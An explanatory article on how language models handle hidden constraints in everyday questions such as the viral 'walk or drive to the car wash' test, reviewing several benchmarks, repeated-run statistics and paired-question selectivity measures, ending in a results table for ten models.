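# Whether AI systems account for the wider system when they answer practical questions, and how to test it

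## What it means to take the wider system into account

In February 2026 a one-line question spread across social media as an informal test of AI chat assistants. It asked whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Kévin, a Mastodon user, posted it on 15 February with the replies of four assistants, all of which recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. Other versions gave the distance as 100 metres or, in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, 100 feet. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, trace the question to Kévin's post and consider it useful because it is so easy. Answering it takes no specialist knowledge, only noticing that the short distance is not enough to decide the answer.

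The question has a few parts that researchers vary separately in their tests. The goal is a clean car. The distance is a surface cue, a prominent detail that suggests a quick answer. The hidden constraint, an unstated condition that must hold before the asker can reach the goal, is that the car has to be at the car wash. A hidden constraint that requires an object or person to be at the destination is a presence constraint. The answer depends only on the goal and the constraint, so it is the same at any distance.

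Actual models change their answers with the distance. In an undated online poll, *I want to wash my car*, the company Opper AI asked some 50 language models, the programs behind chat assistants, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and 28 of 44 votes went to walking. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, justified its vote by health, the environment and the bother of parking. When Opper AI changed the distance to 8,500 metres, 44 of 46 votes went to driving. Amazon's Nova Lite gave the length of the walk as its reason and did not mention that the car has to come along. A model can therefore reach the right answer at 8,500 metres by considering only the distance, the same habit that can lead to the wrong answer at 50 metres.

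### Three kinds of system-level context

The car's location is an example of system-level context, meaning facts about the larger situation that decide whether an answer works, beyond what the question mentions or emphasises. People have good reason to leave such facts out. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi et al., 2026) explains the habit with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give only as much information as the listener needs. Someone asking about the car wash assumes that the listener knows what a car wash does. The wording may still hint at the missing fact. For instance, an elaborate workaround for a simple problem suggests that the person asking can't use the obvious solution.

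Some of this context is made up of preconditions for the goal. For example, someone who needs a certified copy of a document might ask which of two copy shops is cheaper, when the cheaper one cannot certify anything. Li and colleagues sort preconditions into five families: presence, capability (the means cannot do the job), validity (something the plan presupposes is false), scope (the service does not offer what the person needs) and procedure (a required step or time window is missing).

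Other facts concern a person's surroundings, including other people, rules and existing work. For example, an office worker who asks how to tidy a shared spreadsheet might delete a column that looks unused and break a colleague's monthly report. In a much higher-stakes example, Iranmanesh and colleagues describe a doctoral student in the United States who cannot attend her father's burial because of a travel ban. Sensible-sounding advice, such as contacting the international student office or applying for an emergency visa, assumes options that the ban has removed. Their 400 test scenarios build on the work of the economist Amartya Sen, who judged a person's freedom by what that person can actually do with a right or a resource.

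The remaining kind is feedback and delay, where an action now changes the situation later. Suppose a shopkeeper has a slow week and asks whether to cut prices by a third. The sale fills the shop, but some of the buyers would have paid full price a week later, and if the shopkeeper repeats it, regular customers learn to wait for the next one. Advice to cut prices would look good if judged only on the day of the sale, because both of these effects come later.

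These require different things of whoever answers. A careful reader can usually work out a precondition from the goal and common knowledge. It may be impossible to infer the surroundings from the question, and then the best response is to ask about them or to go and look. Accounting for feedback requires working out how the situation will develop over time. Success at one task is therefore weak evidence of success at another, and the car wash question directly tests only preconditions.

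### What a language model does with a question

A language model computes how probable each possible next word or word fragment is, given a text called the prompt. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The same model can therefore recommend walking on one run and driving on the next, so a single screenshot is weak evidence. Li and colleagues put each question to each model seven or ten times, depending on the test. The company that runs an assistant also usually puts its own standing instructions before the user's words in the prompt, so the same model may answer differently in two apps.

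Many models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This takes more time and computing, and users or developers can often choose how much to allow.

An agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps instead of only answering. Software around the model carries out the commands in its output, such as opening a file or sending a message, and returns the results as text. These tools can vary widely. *These Tech Workers Made ChatGPT Drive a Toyota Corolla* (Gault, 2026) reports on a team that had general-purpose models steer a real car round a simple parking-lot course. A chat assistant has to infer where the car is, while an agent may be able to check. If the agent fails to check, the error can take effect before anyone has read about it.

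### The frame problem

Researchers faced the question of unstated facts long before language models. In 1969 the AI pioneers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, which is how to write down in logic what an action changes without also writing down everything it leaves alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of an object that is painted blue and then moved to the garden. A rule for painting and a rule for moving do not together imply that the object is still blue after the move. The programmer has to add that separately, and M actions and N properties require almost M × N such additions. Logicians have more or less solved this technical version. Philosophers, among them Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor, used the name for the wider question of how a reasoner picks out the facts that matter from everything it knows. Suppose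 a robot takes a teacup from a cupboard. If its job is to make tea, the relevant consequence is that it can now fill the cup, but if its job is to clean the cupboard, it is the exposed shelf. Relevance depends on the goal, so a list of relevant facts for one task will not serve for the next. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, cautioned that the philosophical objections gathered under the name are only superficially related to the original problem. Likewise, the car wash example raises the wider question about relevance but not the technical problem, since a language model does not work through a database of logical sentences.

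### Overlooking a fact and falling for a distraction

Overlooking an unstated fact is a different error from being misled by an irrelevant stated one. If a school problem about the price of six apples also gives the shopkeeper's age, the pupil has every fact needed, and the error would be to use the age. Li and colleagues make this distinction between their own tests and older "distractor" benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), which add irrelevant text to self-contained problems. The text of the car wash question omits the decisive fact, and deleting the distance would not supply it.

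The errors can occur together. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,145 questions that ask for a plan or calculation that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and that include numerical details. In results reported in July 2026 for 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the more numbers a question contained, the less often the models identified the impossibility and declined to go ahead. This is an association across questions that the researchers selected because they tended to cause failures, so it is weak evidence of how often such failures occur in ordinary use.

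Li and colleagues added irrelevant descriptive clauses to questions about everyday errands, such as mentioning a couch's light gray cover in a question about moving it. Across the July 2026 versions of ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, this shifted the choices by about two percentage points at most. For models that had been missing the hidden constraint (the couch is too heavy to carry), a clause of the same length stating it helped more. Llama 4 Scout scored 16 points higher with that clause than with the irrelevant one. Extra words alone seem to do little harm, but numbers that look like inputs to a calculation may do more.

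### Rival readings of the failure

Models that can describe in detail how a car wash works have still recommended leaving the car at home when someone wants to get it washed. People have proposed several explanations, and more than one may be true.

The most pessimistic explanation is that the model does not represent the situation at all. Much of what people write about short distances concerns exercise, exhaust fumes and parking. On this view, the model produces more text like that, and nothing in its computation represents a car in a driveway. Nova Lite's answer at 8,500 metres is consistent with this explanation, but a model that has the relevant fact available and fails to apply it could give the same answer.

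Wu and colleagues favour the second explanation, that the model knows the constraint but does not use it. "Knows" here means only that it gives the right fact when asked in another way. They collected replies that had pointed out the impossibility but gone along with the request anyway, then asked the same models about the fact alone, without the task. Each of the four models they tried (Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-R1) answered correctly in more than 90% of these cases. This is good evidence for those cases, but weaker evidence for the general conclusion that the knowledge is present and suppressed, because every one of those replies had already mentioned the problem. The follow-up left out the replies that had gone ahead without mentioning it, which made up between 29% and 60% of replies to the full set, depending on the model. For those replies, we still cannot tell whether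 the model lacked the knowledge or did not use it.

Two small studies of the car wash question also suggest that a model can have a fact without acting on it. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (February 2026), Jo ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times under each of several sets of instructions. The model answered correctly in 30% of runs when given facts about the car, including where it was parked, and in 85% when instructed to spell out the situation and the task before concluding. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (March 2026), scored mention of the constraint separately from the final recommendation. With one long set of instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving in 6 of 20 runs and mentioned the constraint in 7, but did both in only 2, so evidently a recommendation to drive and the reason for it do not have to appear together. The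 scoring relied on fixed lists of phrases, which can miss unusual wording, and twenty runs is a small sample.

The same gap appears in advice about a person's surroundings. In October 2026, Iranmanesh and colleagues used a language model to score replies from 15 other models. One score measured how well a reply reflected the user's situation, and another measured whether the user could actually follow the advice. Every model scored lower on the second, by 24% on average. However, the two five-point scales are worded separately, and the judging model may simply be stricter on one of them.

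Other people blame the question. They argue that nobody with a car in the driveway would ask it, so a cooperative listener looks for a reading that makes sense: perhaps the car is already at the car wash, or the asker only wants to see how long the queue is. Grice's principle can also support them, because a speaker who mentions 50 metres implies that the distance matters. This is a fair objection to relying heavily on one question, but it fits badly with the reasons that models have given. Llama 3.3 70B listed not having to start the car as an advantage of walking, and a reply that IBM quotes mentions the time lost "starting the car, pulling out and finding a spot". Both replies assume that the asker has the car, which rules out the charitable reading. Test designers can also screen for ambiguity, as Li and colleagues did by keeping only scenarios in which at least four of five human raters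 chose the same action.

The problem may be partly due to older models, or to models answering with little or no reasoning. In the results of Iranmanesh and colleagues, the gap between grasping a situation and giving usable advice was 28 to 37% for the four weakest models and only 5% for GPT-6.1-Sol, the strongest. Yet GPT-6.1-Sol's advice scored just 3.08 out of 5 for safety, so a better grasp of the situation had not made its advice safe to follow. Models also often failed on presence constraints in July 2026, when Li and colleagues asked ten of them, at default reasoning settings, whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car. The average model correctly chose driving 46% of the time. All ten are older than GPT-6.1-Sol, which may do better. The original question is no longer a reliable test, because a model trained after February 2026 may have been trained on text containing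 both the question and its answer.

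## Single questions and what their failure rates show

Opper AI also ran the car wash question as a controlled test in February 2026, described in Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Each of the 53 models received the 50-metre question with no other instructions and had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. When each model was asked once, 11 chose driving. Opper AI then asked every model ten more times. Five chose driving every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite). Another 33 never did, including GPT-5.2, every Llama and Mistral model, and every Claude model except Opus 4.6. The remaining 15 gave both answers.

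The ranking does not closely follow the models' general ability. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was right ten times out of ten, while the larger and newer Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times.

When the question was repeated, the models did about as well on average as in the single runs, with 106 correct answers in 530 runs (20%) compared with 21%. Wunderlich writes that the results got worse with repetition, since only five of the 11 models that passed once went on to pass all ten runs, but ten correct answers in a row is a much harder standard than one.

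### What ten runs can establish

If a model has the same chance *p* of being right on every run, and the runs are independent, its chance of being right on all *n* runs is *pⁿ*. A model that is right 70% of the time has about a 3% chance of being right ten times in a row (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03).

| Chance of being right on each run | All of three runs right | All of ten runs right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 0.1% |
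| 70% | 34% | 3% |
| 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% |

A tester knows the score and has to estimate the underlying rate. GPT-5 answered this question correctly in seven of ten runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 89% for its underlying rate (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples). That range is too wide to meaningfully rank the models that scored six, seven and eight out of ten.

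The perfect scores and the zeros are also less certain than they look. Ten out of ten is compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%, and zero out of ten with a rate as high as 28%. A model that recommends driving one time in ten would still score zero in about 35% of such tests, so the zeros don't establish Wunderlich's conclusion that the correct answer "isn't accessible" to the 33 models that never gave it. A tester needs 59 correct answers in a row to be 95% confident that a model fails less than 5% of the time.

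A single run can understate or overstate how often a model answers correctly. GLM-4.7 chose walking on its first run and driving in six of the next ten. Perplexity's Sonar chose driving on its first run, arguing that a walker burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. It made the same argument in all ten later runs but chose walking. If only final answers are scored, Sonar's first run counts as correct even though its reasoning never used the constraint, which is one reason researchers moved on to paired questions.

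### The people who chose walking

A common reply to the test was that people would fail it too. Opper AI had Rapidata put the same two-button question to about 10,000 people, and 71.5% of them chose driving, with a sampling error of less than one percentage point. In Wunderlich's article, seven of the 53 models scored above 71.5% and 46 scored below it, although Wunderlich says that people did better than 48. One of the 46 is GPT-5, whose score of 70% is too imprecise to distinguish from the human figure.

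The reply is partly right, because more than a quarter of the people gave the same wrong answer as the models that failed. Some presumably missed the constraint, and others may have pressed a button without reading properly. As Wunderlich puts it, they had "two buttons and no time to think", whereas each model had to write out a reason.

The two percentages also measure different things. Each person answered once, so 71.5% is a share of people, most of whom might give the same answer every time. GPT-5's 70% is a share of runs, so the same user could get opposite advice on two occasions. The survey is a fair baseline for quick answers to a stranger's question, but a poor guide to how often people who actually want to clean their car set off without it, because they would notice the mistake by the time they arrived.

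### Larger collections of questions

More runs make the estimate for one question more precise, but they can't show whether a model would answer a different question correctly. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) therefore collected 100 questions, five in each of 20 categories, and reported results for eight Claude and GPT models in March 2026. One category covers presence constraints, with questions such as whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car to an agency across the street. Other categories cover remedies that depend on the broken device, and stereotypes such as the assumption that a surgeon is a man.

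The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, answered 80.3% correctly, and the worst, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, managed 39.7%. Presence constraints were among the hardest questions. The eight models averaged 40% on them, and both versions of GPT-4o got every one wrong. Translating the questions into Chinese lowered the average score over the whole set from 66.6% to 64.0%, which suggests that the failures do not depend much on English phrasing. (Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking did better in Chinese, at 83.3% against 77.3%.)

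The small number of questions limits what these scores can show. Each category has only five questions, so one badly written question can move its score by 20 points. If the 100 questions are a sample of all the similar questions someone could have written, the overall scores have a margin of error of up to eight points. The scores of the four Claude models lie within six points of one another.

Tang also measures consistency, meaning the share of questions that a model gets right on every run. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking scored 74.0% and GPT-4o mini scored 24.0%. The measure is stricter with more runs, but Tang is inconsistent about how many there were. It reports ten runs per question, but also 300 responses per model to 100 questions, which would be three runs each. The category results fit three runs, because they are multiples of one fifteenth, as they would be with five questions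 per category and three runs each. A model with a 90% chance of getting a question right on each run would get it right on all three runs 73% of the time, but on all ten runs only 35% of the time, so these consistency scores are not comparable with Opper AI's.

Larger collections can also test whether a model applies a constraint it has been given, which is simpler than spotting a hidden one. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, built a set of 500 two-option questions called Real-Life Constrained QA. They took pairs of words that people readily associate, used them as surface cues, and had a GPT model write everyday scenarios around templates such as "tool required" and "vehicle required". In each scenario, the tempting option breaks a condition given in the prompt.

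The error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. Random guessing would give 50%, so DeepSeek's result is closer to guessing than to Gemini's. The GPT figure is harder to compare with the others because a GPT model wrote the questions.

Hu and colleagues explain such errors by how often the training text contains each association. In slightly simplified form, their main result is

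P(shortcut answer) / P(correct answer) ≳ (*f*ₛ / *f*꜀) × (*c*ₛ / *c*꜀)

Here *f*ₛ is how often the training text pairs the surface cue with its usual task, such as short distances with the choice to walk, and *f*꜀ is the corresponding frequency for the cue that matters. The terms *c*ₛ and *c*꜀ are the model's confidence in its answer after following each cue. If the training text pairs short distances with walking far more often than it pairs car washes with the need to bring a car, the model will probably recommend walking.

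The derivation assumes that the rest of the prompt does not change the relative weight of the two cues. It depends mostly on this assumption, since a model that cannot use the prompt to choose between cues has little left to go on except frequency. Hu and colleagues accept that the assumption fails when a model has often seen the two cues together in training, and that the model may then avoid the error. The error rates alone cannot confirm the explanation, because they contain no information about the frequencies.

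### Conditions inside a story

Researchers can vary how a question presents its conditions more cleanly in mathematics, because the correct answer can stay the same. In *From Abstract to Contextual*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote competition problems as stories and tested 61 models, most of them from 2025 or earlier. The benchmark is called ContextMATH in their preprint and CORE-MATH in the abstract published in the proceedings of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

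One of the original problems asks for the number of ordered triples of positive integers, none greater than 3⁶, whose cubes add up to a multiple of 3⁷. The answer is the remainder when this number is divided by 1,000. In the first rewrite, the integers become the outputs of three components in an energy system, and the story gives the bound and the divisor directly, as 729 and 2,187. In the second, they become the steps of three drones, and the solver has to work out both numbers. The threshold in this story is a power of 3, and 250 steps are allowed but 2,000 are not, so it must be 729. An energy total of 8,748 meets the divisibility condition and 1,458 does not. Since 8,748 is 4 × 2,187 and 1,458 is 2 × 729, the required divisor is 2,187.

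The first kind of rewrite lowered scores by 13 percentage points on average, for both open-source and proprietary models. The second lowered them by 34 points for open-source models and 20 for proprietary ones. GPT-5 solved 27 of the 30 problems (90.0%) from the 2025 AIME, an American school competition, but only 24 (80.0%) after the first kind of rewrite and 20 (66.7%) after the second.

Cao and colleagues also checked whether the models could state the mathematical problem behind the story. GPT-5 did so correctly 81.4% of the time, and when it did, it solved the problem 82.7% of the time. So it made mistakes both in understanding the story and in doing the mathematics. These results bear only indirectly on the car wash question, because the text still contains everything the solver needs. But they do show that models can miss a condition because a story expresses it less directly.

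### Ambiguous questions

Some of the lost points may come from errors in the questions. The original problem about triples allows the integers to equal 729, but the drone story says that the steps must remain "below" the threshold. Taken literally, this rules out 729 and changes the answer from 735 to 422. Three experts had reviewed the problems for mathematical equivalence, but a model that read the story carefully could still lose the point. This one error does not explain an average fall of 20 or 34 points, but it is in the example that Cao and colleagues chose to illustrate their method.

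It is even harder to say which answer to an everyday question is correct. One BrainBench item asks whether someone whose internet connection is down should google the troubleshooting steps or call the provider. The official answer is to call, because googling needs the connection, but many people would search on their phone using mobile data. Another item asks whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore. The official answer is to sail, because the boat has to be there, but a boat that needs repair may not be fit to sail. On both questions, a model could be marked wrong because its answer accounts for more of the situation than the official answer does.

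Tang intended every question to be trivially easy for people but did not collect human answers. All eight models got the same three questions wrong every time. Those three might be the most revealing in the set, or their official answers might be wrong. A few dozen human answers would probably show which is true.

A small rewording can also remove the constraint. Hu and colleagues' version of the car wash question begins "I want to go to a car wash" and never mentions washing a car. Someone might go there to ask about prices or to meet a friend who works there, and then walking 50 metres is sensible. The original wording, "I want to wash my car", is much less open to this objection because it states the goal.

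### SimpleBench from 2024 to 2026

The longest series of scores on questions like these comes from SimpleBench, a multiple-choice test of reasoning about space, time and social situations that also includes trick questions. It has 213 questions with six options each, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page. The published score is the average of five runs. The standard prompt describes the model as an expert at reasoning who always picks "the most realistic answer", which may make it more likely to look for tricks than an ordinary user's question would.

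OpenAI's o1-preview led SimpleBench in 2024 with 41.7%. By November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4%, according to the benchmark's official leaderboard. Doroshenko, who tracks benchmark records, noted in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The highest score on record is Claude Fable 5.1's 86.6%, listed in *SimpleBench* (2026), the software company Tabbit's copy of the leaderboard from 8 September 2026.

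| Model | Score | When recorded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 41.7% | 2024 | SimpleBench |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June version) | 62.4% | 2025 | SimpleBench |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 76.4% | November 2025 | SimpleBench |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 79.6% | by June 2026 | Doroshenko |
| Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% | June 2026 | Doroshenko |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 86.5% | September 2026 | Tabbit |
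| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% | September 2026 | Tabbit |

The human baseline on SimpleBench is 83.7%. By 21 November 2026, the statement that people outperform every tested model had been struck out on the benchmark's page. The rise in model scores from 41.7% to 86.6% is far too large to be chance, and it makes any general claim from 2024 about language models and trick questions out of date.

It is much less clear whether the best models have now passed people. Claude Fable 5.1 leads the human baseline by 2.9 points, but that baseline comes from only nine people, who answered 25 questions each. Even if all nine were equally good, the margin of error would be about five points either way, and differences between them would widen it. In 2024 the Simple Bench page gave a higher estimate, that English-speaking people could score above 90%, which would put Fable 5.1 behind. The baseline is also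 for people without specialist training, so it does not show how well a careful person could do.

### Questions that leak into training

A rising score can also mean that the models have seen the questions before. This is mostly not a concern for Opper AI's February results, because the models predate the question's fame, but it is for later repeats. On Hu and colleagues' explanation, once thousands of web pages mention a car wash, a distance of 50 metres and the advice to drive, a model can learn that these go together without getting any better at questions where a boat or a rental car has to come along too.

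The models averaged 95% on exponential growth, the easiest category in BrainBench, and Tang similarly suspects that they had seen many classic examples in training, such as the puzzle about lily pads that double in number every day. Leakage could also explain part of the fall in the mathematics scores. The original competition problems were online before some of the models were trained, and the rewritten stories were new, so the original scores may be too high.

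The usual defence is to keep questions private, as the makers of SimpleBench do with all but a public set. This makes copying less likely but doesn't rule it out, because testing a company's model means sending the questions to its servers. The alternative is to write new questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper from 24 November, does this with 544 elementary prompts, some with images. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

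The five best of the 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. When a model had to answer all four prompts in a family correctly, these five averaged 85.8%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Most of the gap that Kelly and colleagues present as a serious lack of reliability comes from requiring four correct answers instead of one. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right about 89% of the time.

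They also kept only original questions that at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got wrong in four attempts, so the failure rates are probably higher than they would be on a random sample of easy questions. The exam provides little evidence about hidden constraints, because visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers and only four of the 136 families (16 prompts) test commonsense and physical reasoning.

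## Paired questions that test whether the constraint changes the answer

A model that recommends driving to the car wash may have taken into account that the car has to be there. Or it may recommend driving whenever someone asks whether to walk or drive, because driving is the cautious answer. Asking more questions in which the vehicle has to come along, such as how to return a rental car or get a boat to a repair dock, wouldn't show which explanation is right, because a model that always picks the cautious option would answer them all correctly.

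A tester can tell them apart by asking a second question in which the constraint no longer applies. Suppose someone wants to go to the same car wash, 50 metres away, to buy a gift card. The car can stay at home, so walking is the sensible choice. A model that recommended driving because the car had to be there should change its answer, whereas a model that always recommends driving will not. Sonar's pollution argument for driving in Wunderlich's test, if valid, would apply equally to the gift card trip.

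Li and colleagues score models on such pairs. In the constraint-present version of a question the hidden constraint applies, and in the constraint-absent version an edit has removed it. They track one option across both versions, the constraint-respecting action, which is whatever the constraint would require (here, driving). There are four possible patterns of answers:

| Wash the car | Buy a gift card | What the pattern shows |
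|---|---|---|
| Drive | Walk | The answer follows the constraint |
| Drive | Drive | Over-applied constraint |
| Walk | Walk | Missed constraint |
| Walk | Drive | Reversed |

A test made up only of constraint-present questions gives full marks for both of the patterns that begin with "drive".

### Selectivity and balanced accuracy

Let p_A be the probability that a model picks the constraint-respecting action when the constraint is present, and p_R the probability that it picks the same action when the constraint is absent. Selectivity is the difference:

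S = p_A − p_R

A model that always follows the constraint when it applies, and never when it doesn't, has a selectivity of 1. Any model that ignores the constraint has a selectivity of 0, whether it always says "drive", always says "walk" or picks at random. A negative value means the model follows the constraint more often when it doesn't apply than when it does.

Balanced accuracy puts the same information on the scale of an ordinary test score. It is the average of the model's accuracy on the two versions:

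½ × [p_A + (1 − p_R)] = (1 + S) / 2

Ordinary accuracy, on constraint-present questions alone, is just p_A. Subtracting one from the other gives

p_A − (1 + S) / 2 = ½ × [p_R − (1 − p_A)]

Here p_R is how often a system applies a constraint when it shouldn't, and 1 − p_A is how often it misses one it should apply. Ordinary accuracy therefore exceeds balanced accuracy by half the difference between the two error rates.

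A model that always says "drive" has p_A = 1 and p_R = 1. Its ordinary accuracy is perfect, but its selectivity is 0 and its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as guessing. In the July 2026 results of Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had p_A = 1.00 and p_R = 0.18, for a selectivity of 0.82 and a balanced accuracy of 0.91, so ordinary accuracy overstates its performance by 0.09. GPT-5.4 had p_A = 0.92 and p_R = 0.31, for a selectivity of 0.61 and a balanced accuracy of about 0.81. Ordinary accuracy overstates its performance by about 0.11, which is half the difference between its 31% over-application rate and its 8% miss rate. The two models are 8 points apart in ordinary accuracy and 21 points apart in selectivity.

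An unpaired test can also understate accuracy. *RPCBench* (2026) contains 400 pairs of requests for recommendations, in which one request is sound and the other rests on a faulty premise. In results from September 2026, 11 models pointed out the fault in 49.5% of the faulty requests and wrongly objected to only 0.55% of the sound ones. Nearly all of their errors were misses, so their score on the faulty requests alone is 25 points below their balanced accuracy of 74%. Whether an unpaired test overstates or understates accuracy depends on which error is more common, and a tester needs both halves of the pair to find that out.

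Selectivity is also incomplete without the two rates used to calculate it. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) applies the same measure to models that have given an answer and then receive a suggestion to change it. One model accepted every suggestion, so it accepted 100% of the correct ones but had a selectivity of zero. Claude 3.5 Haiku accepted 99.8% of correct suggestions and 47.6% of wrong ones, while GPT-4o mini accepted 31.6% and 3.9%. Both have positive selectivity (52 and 28 points), but Haiku's main fault is accepting wrong suggestions, while GPT-4o mini's is failing to accept correct ones.

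None of these measures shows how a model arrives at its answer. If couches often appear with vans in the training text, and lamps with carrying, a model could pass a pair of questions about moving furniture through word association alone. For this reason, Li and colleagues limit their claims to behaviour. They did also find, however, that in seven open-weight models the constraint shifted the preference for walking but did not override the effect of distance.

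### The Heuristic Override Benchmark

Before making carefully matched pairs, Li and colleagues built a broader set of 500 prompts, the Heuristic Override Benchmark, to find out how widely the car wash failure occurs. Each scenario combines a surface cue with a hidden constraint. The four families of cues are proximity ("only 5 minutes away"), efficiency ("the quickest way"), cost ("the free option") and names that sound right, such as a gas station for a tyre repair. Constraints fall into five families, which are presence, capability, validity, scope and procedure. Fifteen of the 20 combinations of cue and constraint families produced natural scenarios.

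The set has 142 basic constraint-present questions and 141 rewrites with the constraint removed. Another 90 prompts vary the strength of the cue, 97 vary how explicitly the question states the constraint, and 30 are controls with no conflict. Li and colleagues ran each prompt ten times on each of 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several smaller open-weight models. A model judge, Qwen3-32B, graded the free-form answers.

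On average, the models answered 84.2% of the basic questions correctly, ranging from 70.6% for GPT-OSS-120B to 93.5% for Kimi K2.5. Accuracy was 61.5% on the presence constraints, compared with 82% to 93% on the other families. Presence constraints were the hardest family for 12 of the 14 models, and Llama 4 Scout got only 29.4% of them right. In 19 scenarios written with three cue strengths, accuracy rose from 70.0% with the strongest cue to 76.1% with the middle one and 84.3% with the weakest. In the car wash scenario, the cues from strongest to weakest were distances of 50 metres, a ten-minute walk and two miles.

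The rewrites gave the first sign that models over-apply constraints. The models averaged 73.9% accuracy on them, and 11 of the 14 did worse than on the originals. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88.9% to 63.0%. GPT-OSS-120B, the weakest model on the originals, rose to 87.2%.

These figures are not a sound basis for calculating selectivity because the questions are not minimal pairs, which differ only in the fact under test. Li and colleagues audited 100 of the pairs, checking whether the two versions differed in length by no more than two words and had a character similarity of at least 0.80. Only four pairs met both criteria. On average, the versions differed in length by ten words.

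The car wash pair changes more than the constraint. In the original, someone needs to have a car washed before a road trip tomorrow, and the car wash is five minutes from the person's apartment. In the rewrite, the person is picking up a gift card for a friend's birthday, and the road trip and the apartment are no longer mentioned. If a model changes its answer from driving to walking, the constraint might be the reason, but so might the missing road trip, since people usually take road trips by car. The prompts that state the constraint more openly have a similar defect. In the most explicit car wash prompt, the car is parked at home and the question changes to how to get it to the car wash.

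The choice of pairs can change which model looks better. GPT-OSS-120B scores 79% and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 76% when accuracy is averaged over the originals and the rewrites. On the properly matched pairs that Li and colleagues wrote next, Opus 4.6 leads 91% to 82%. They also changed the answer format and the marking, so better matching may not be the only reason the order reversed.

### How Li and colleagues built CORE-100

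CORE-100 keeps the 15 combinations of cue and constraint but replaces the loose rewrites with 100 scenarios, each written as a matched pair. Li and colleagues drafted 141 candidates with help from Claude. In each one, they changed a single fact and kept the goal, the two options and the format the same. For example, changing "couch" to "lamp" replaces an object too heavy to carry with one that anyone can carry. The versions in the final 100 pairs differ in length by a quarter of a word on average, and all the pairs meet the standard that only four of the earlier pairs met. Each scenario has two further versions with an added clause, one stating the constraint and the other giving an irrelevant detail.

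Five human raters then decided the right answer for each version by choosing an option or answering "both", "depends" or "neither". They also rated their own confidence and how natural the text sounded. The raters came from a pool of 22 trained annotators, and within each round no rater saw two versions of the same scenario. Two auditors compared the versions side by side to check that only the intended fact had changed. A scenario was included only if at least four of the five raters agreed on the action, their confidence was fairly high and both auditors approved. The edit also had to switch the raters' preference from one option to the other.

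The process removed many arguable questions. One excluded scenario assumed that household bleach is unsuitable for a swimming pool, but people can use it. Another assumed that a jewellery shop won't replace a watch battery, but many do. A third depended on whether an urgent-care clinic treats simple fractures. The process also seems to have removed the car wash scenario, since the list of exclusions includes scenario A1-001, the number of the car wash question in the earlier benchmark.

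To rule out choosing questions that the models would do badly on, Li and colleagues froze the scenarios in three batches before showing them to any model. They recorded a hash of each batch, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text. They also preregistered the study on 10 July 2026, fixing the main analysis in advance, and later logged five amendments. The most substantial lowered the minimum naturalness rating from 4 to 3 out of 5, because the original threshold would have excluded every scenario that met the other criteria. Seventeen of the 100 scenarios had also appeared in a design pilot, but leaving them out does not change the main finding.

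Ten models then answered every version seven times in July 2026, at their default reasoning settings and with no standing instructions. Each answer had to begin with a choice between two labelled options, whose order varied between scenarios. A simple program recorded the choice, which avoids the errors a model judge makes when it applies a constraint that the edit has removed.

### Results for ten models

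| Model (July 2026) | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy | Rank by p_A | Rank by balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 | 2= | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 | 2= | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 | 1 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.897 | 4 | 5 |
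| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.857 | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.826 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.819 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 | 7 | 9 |
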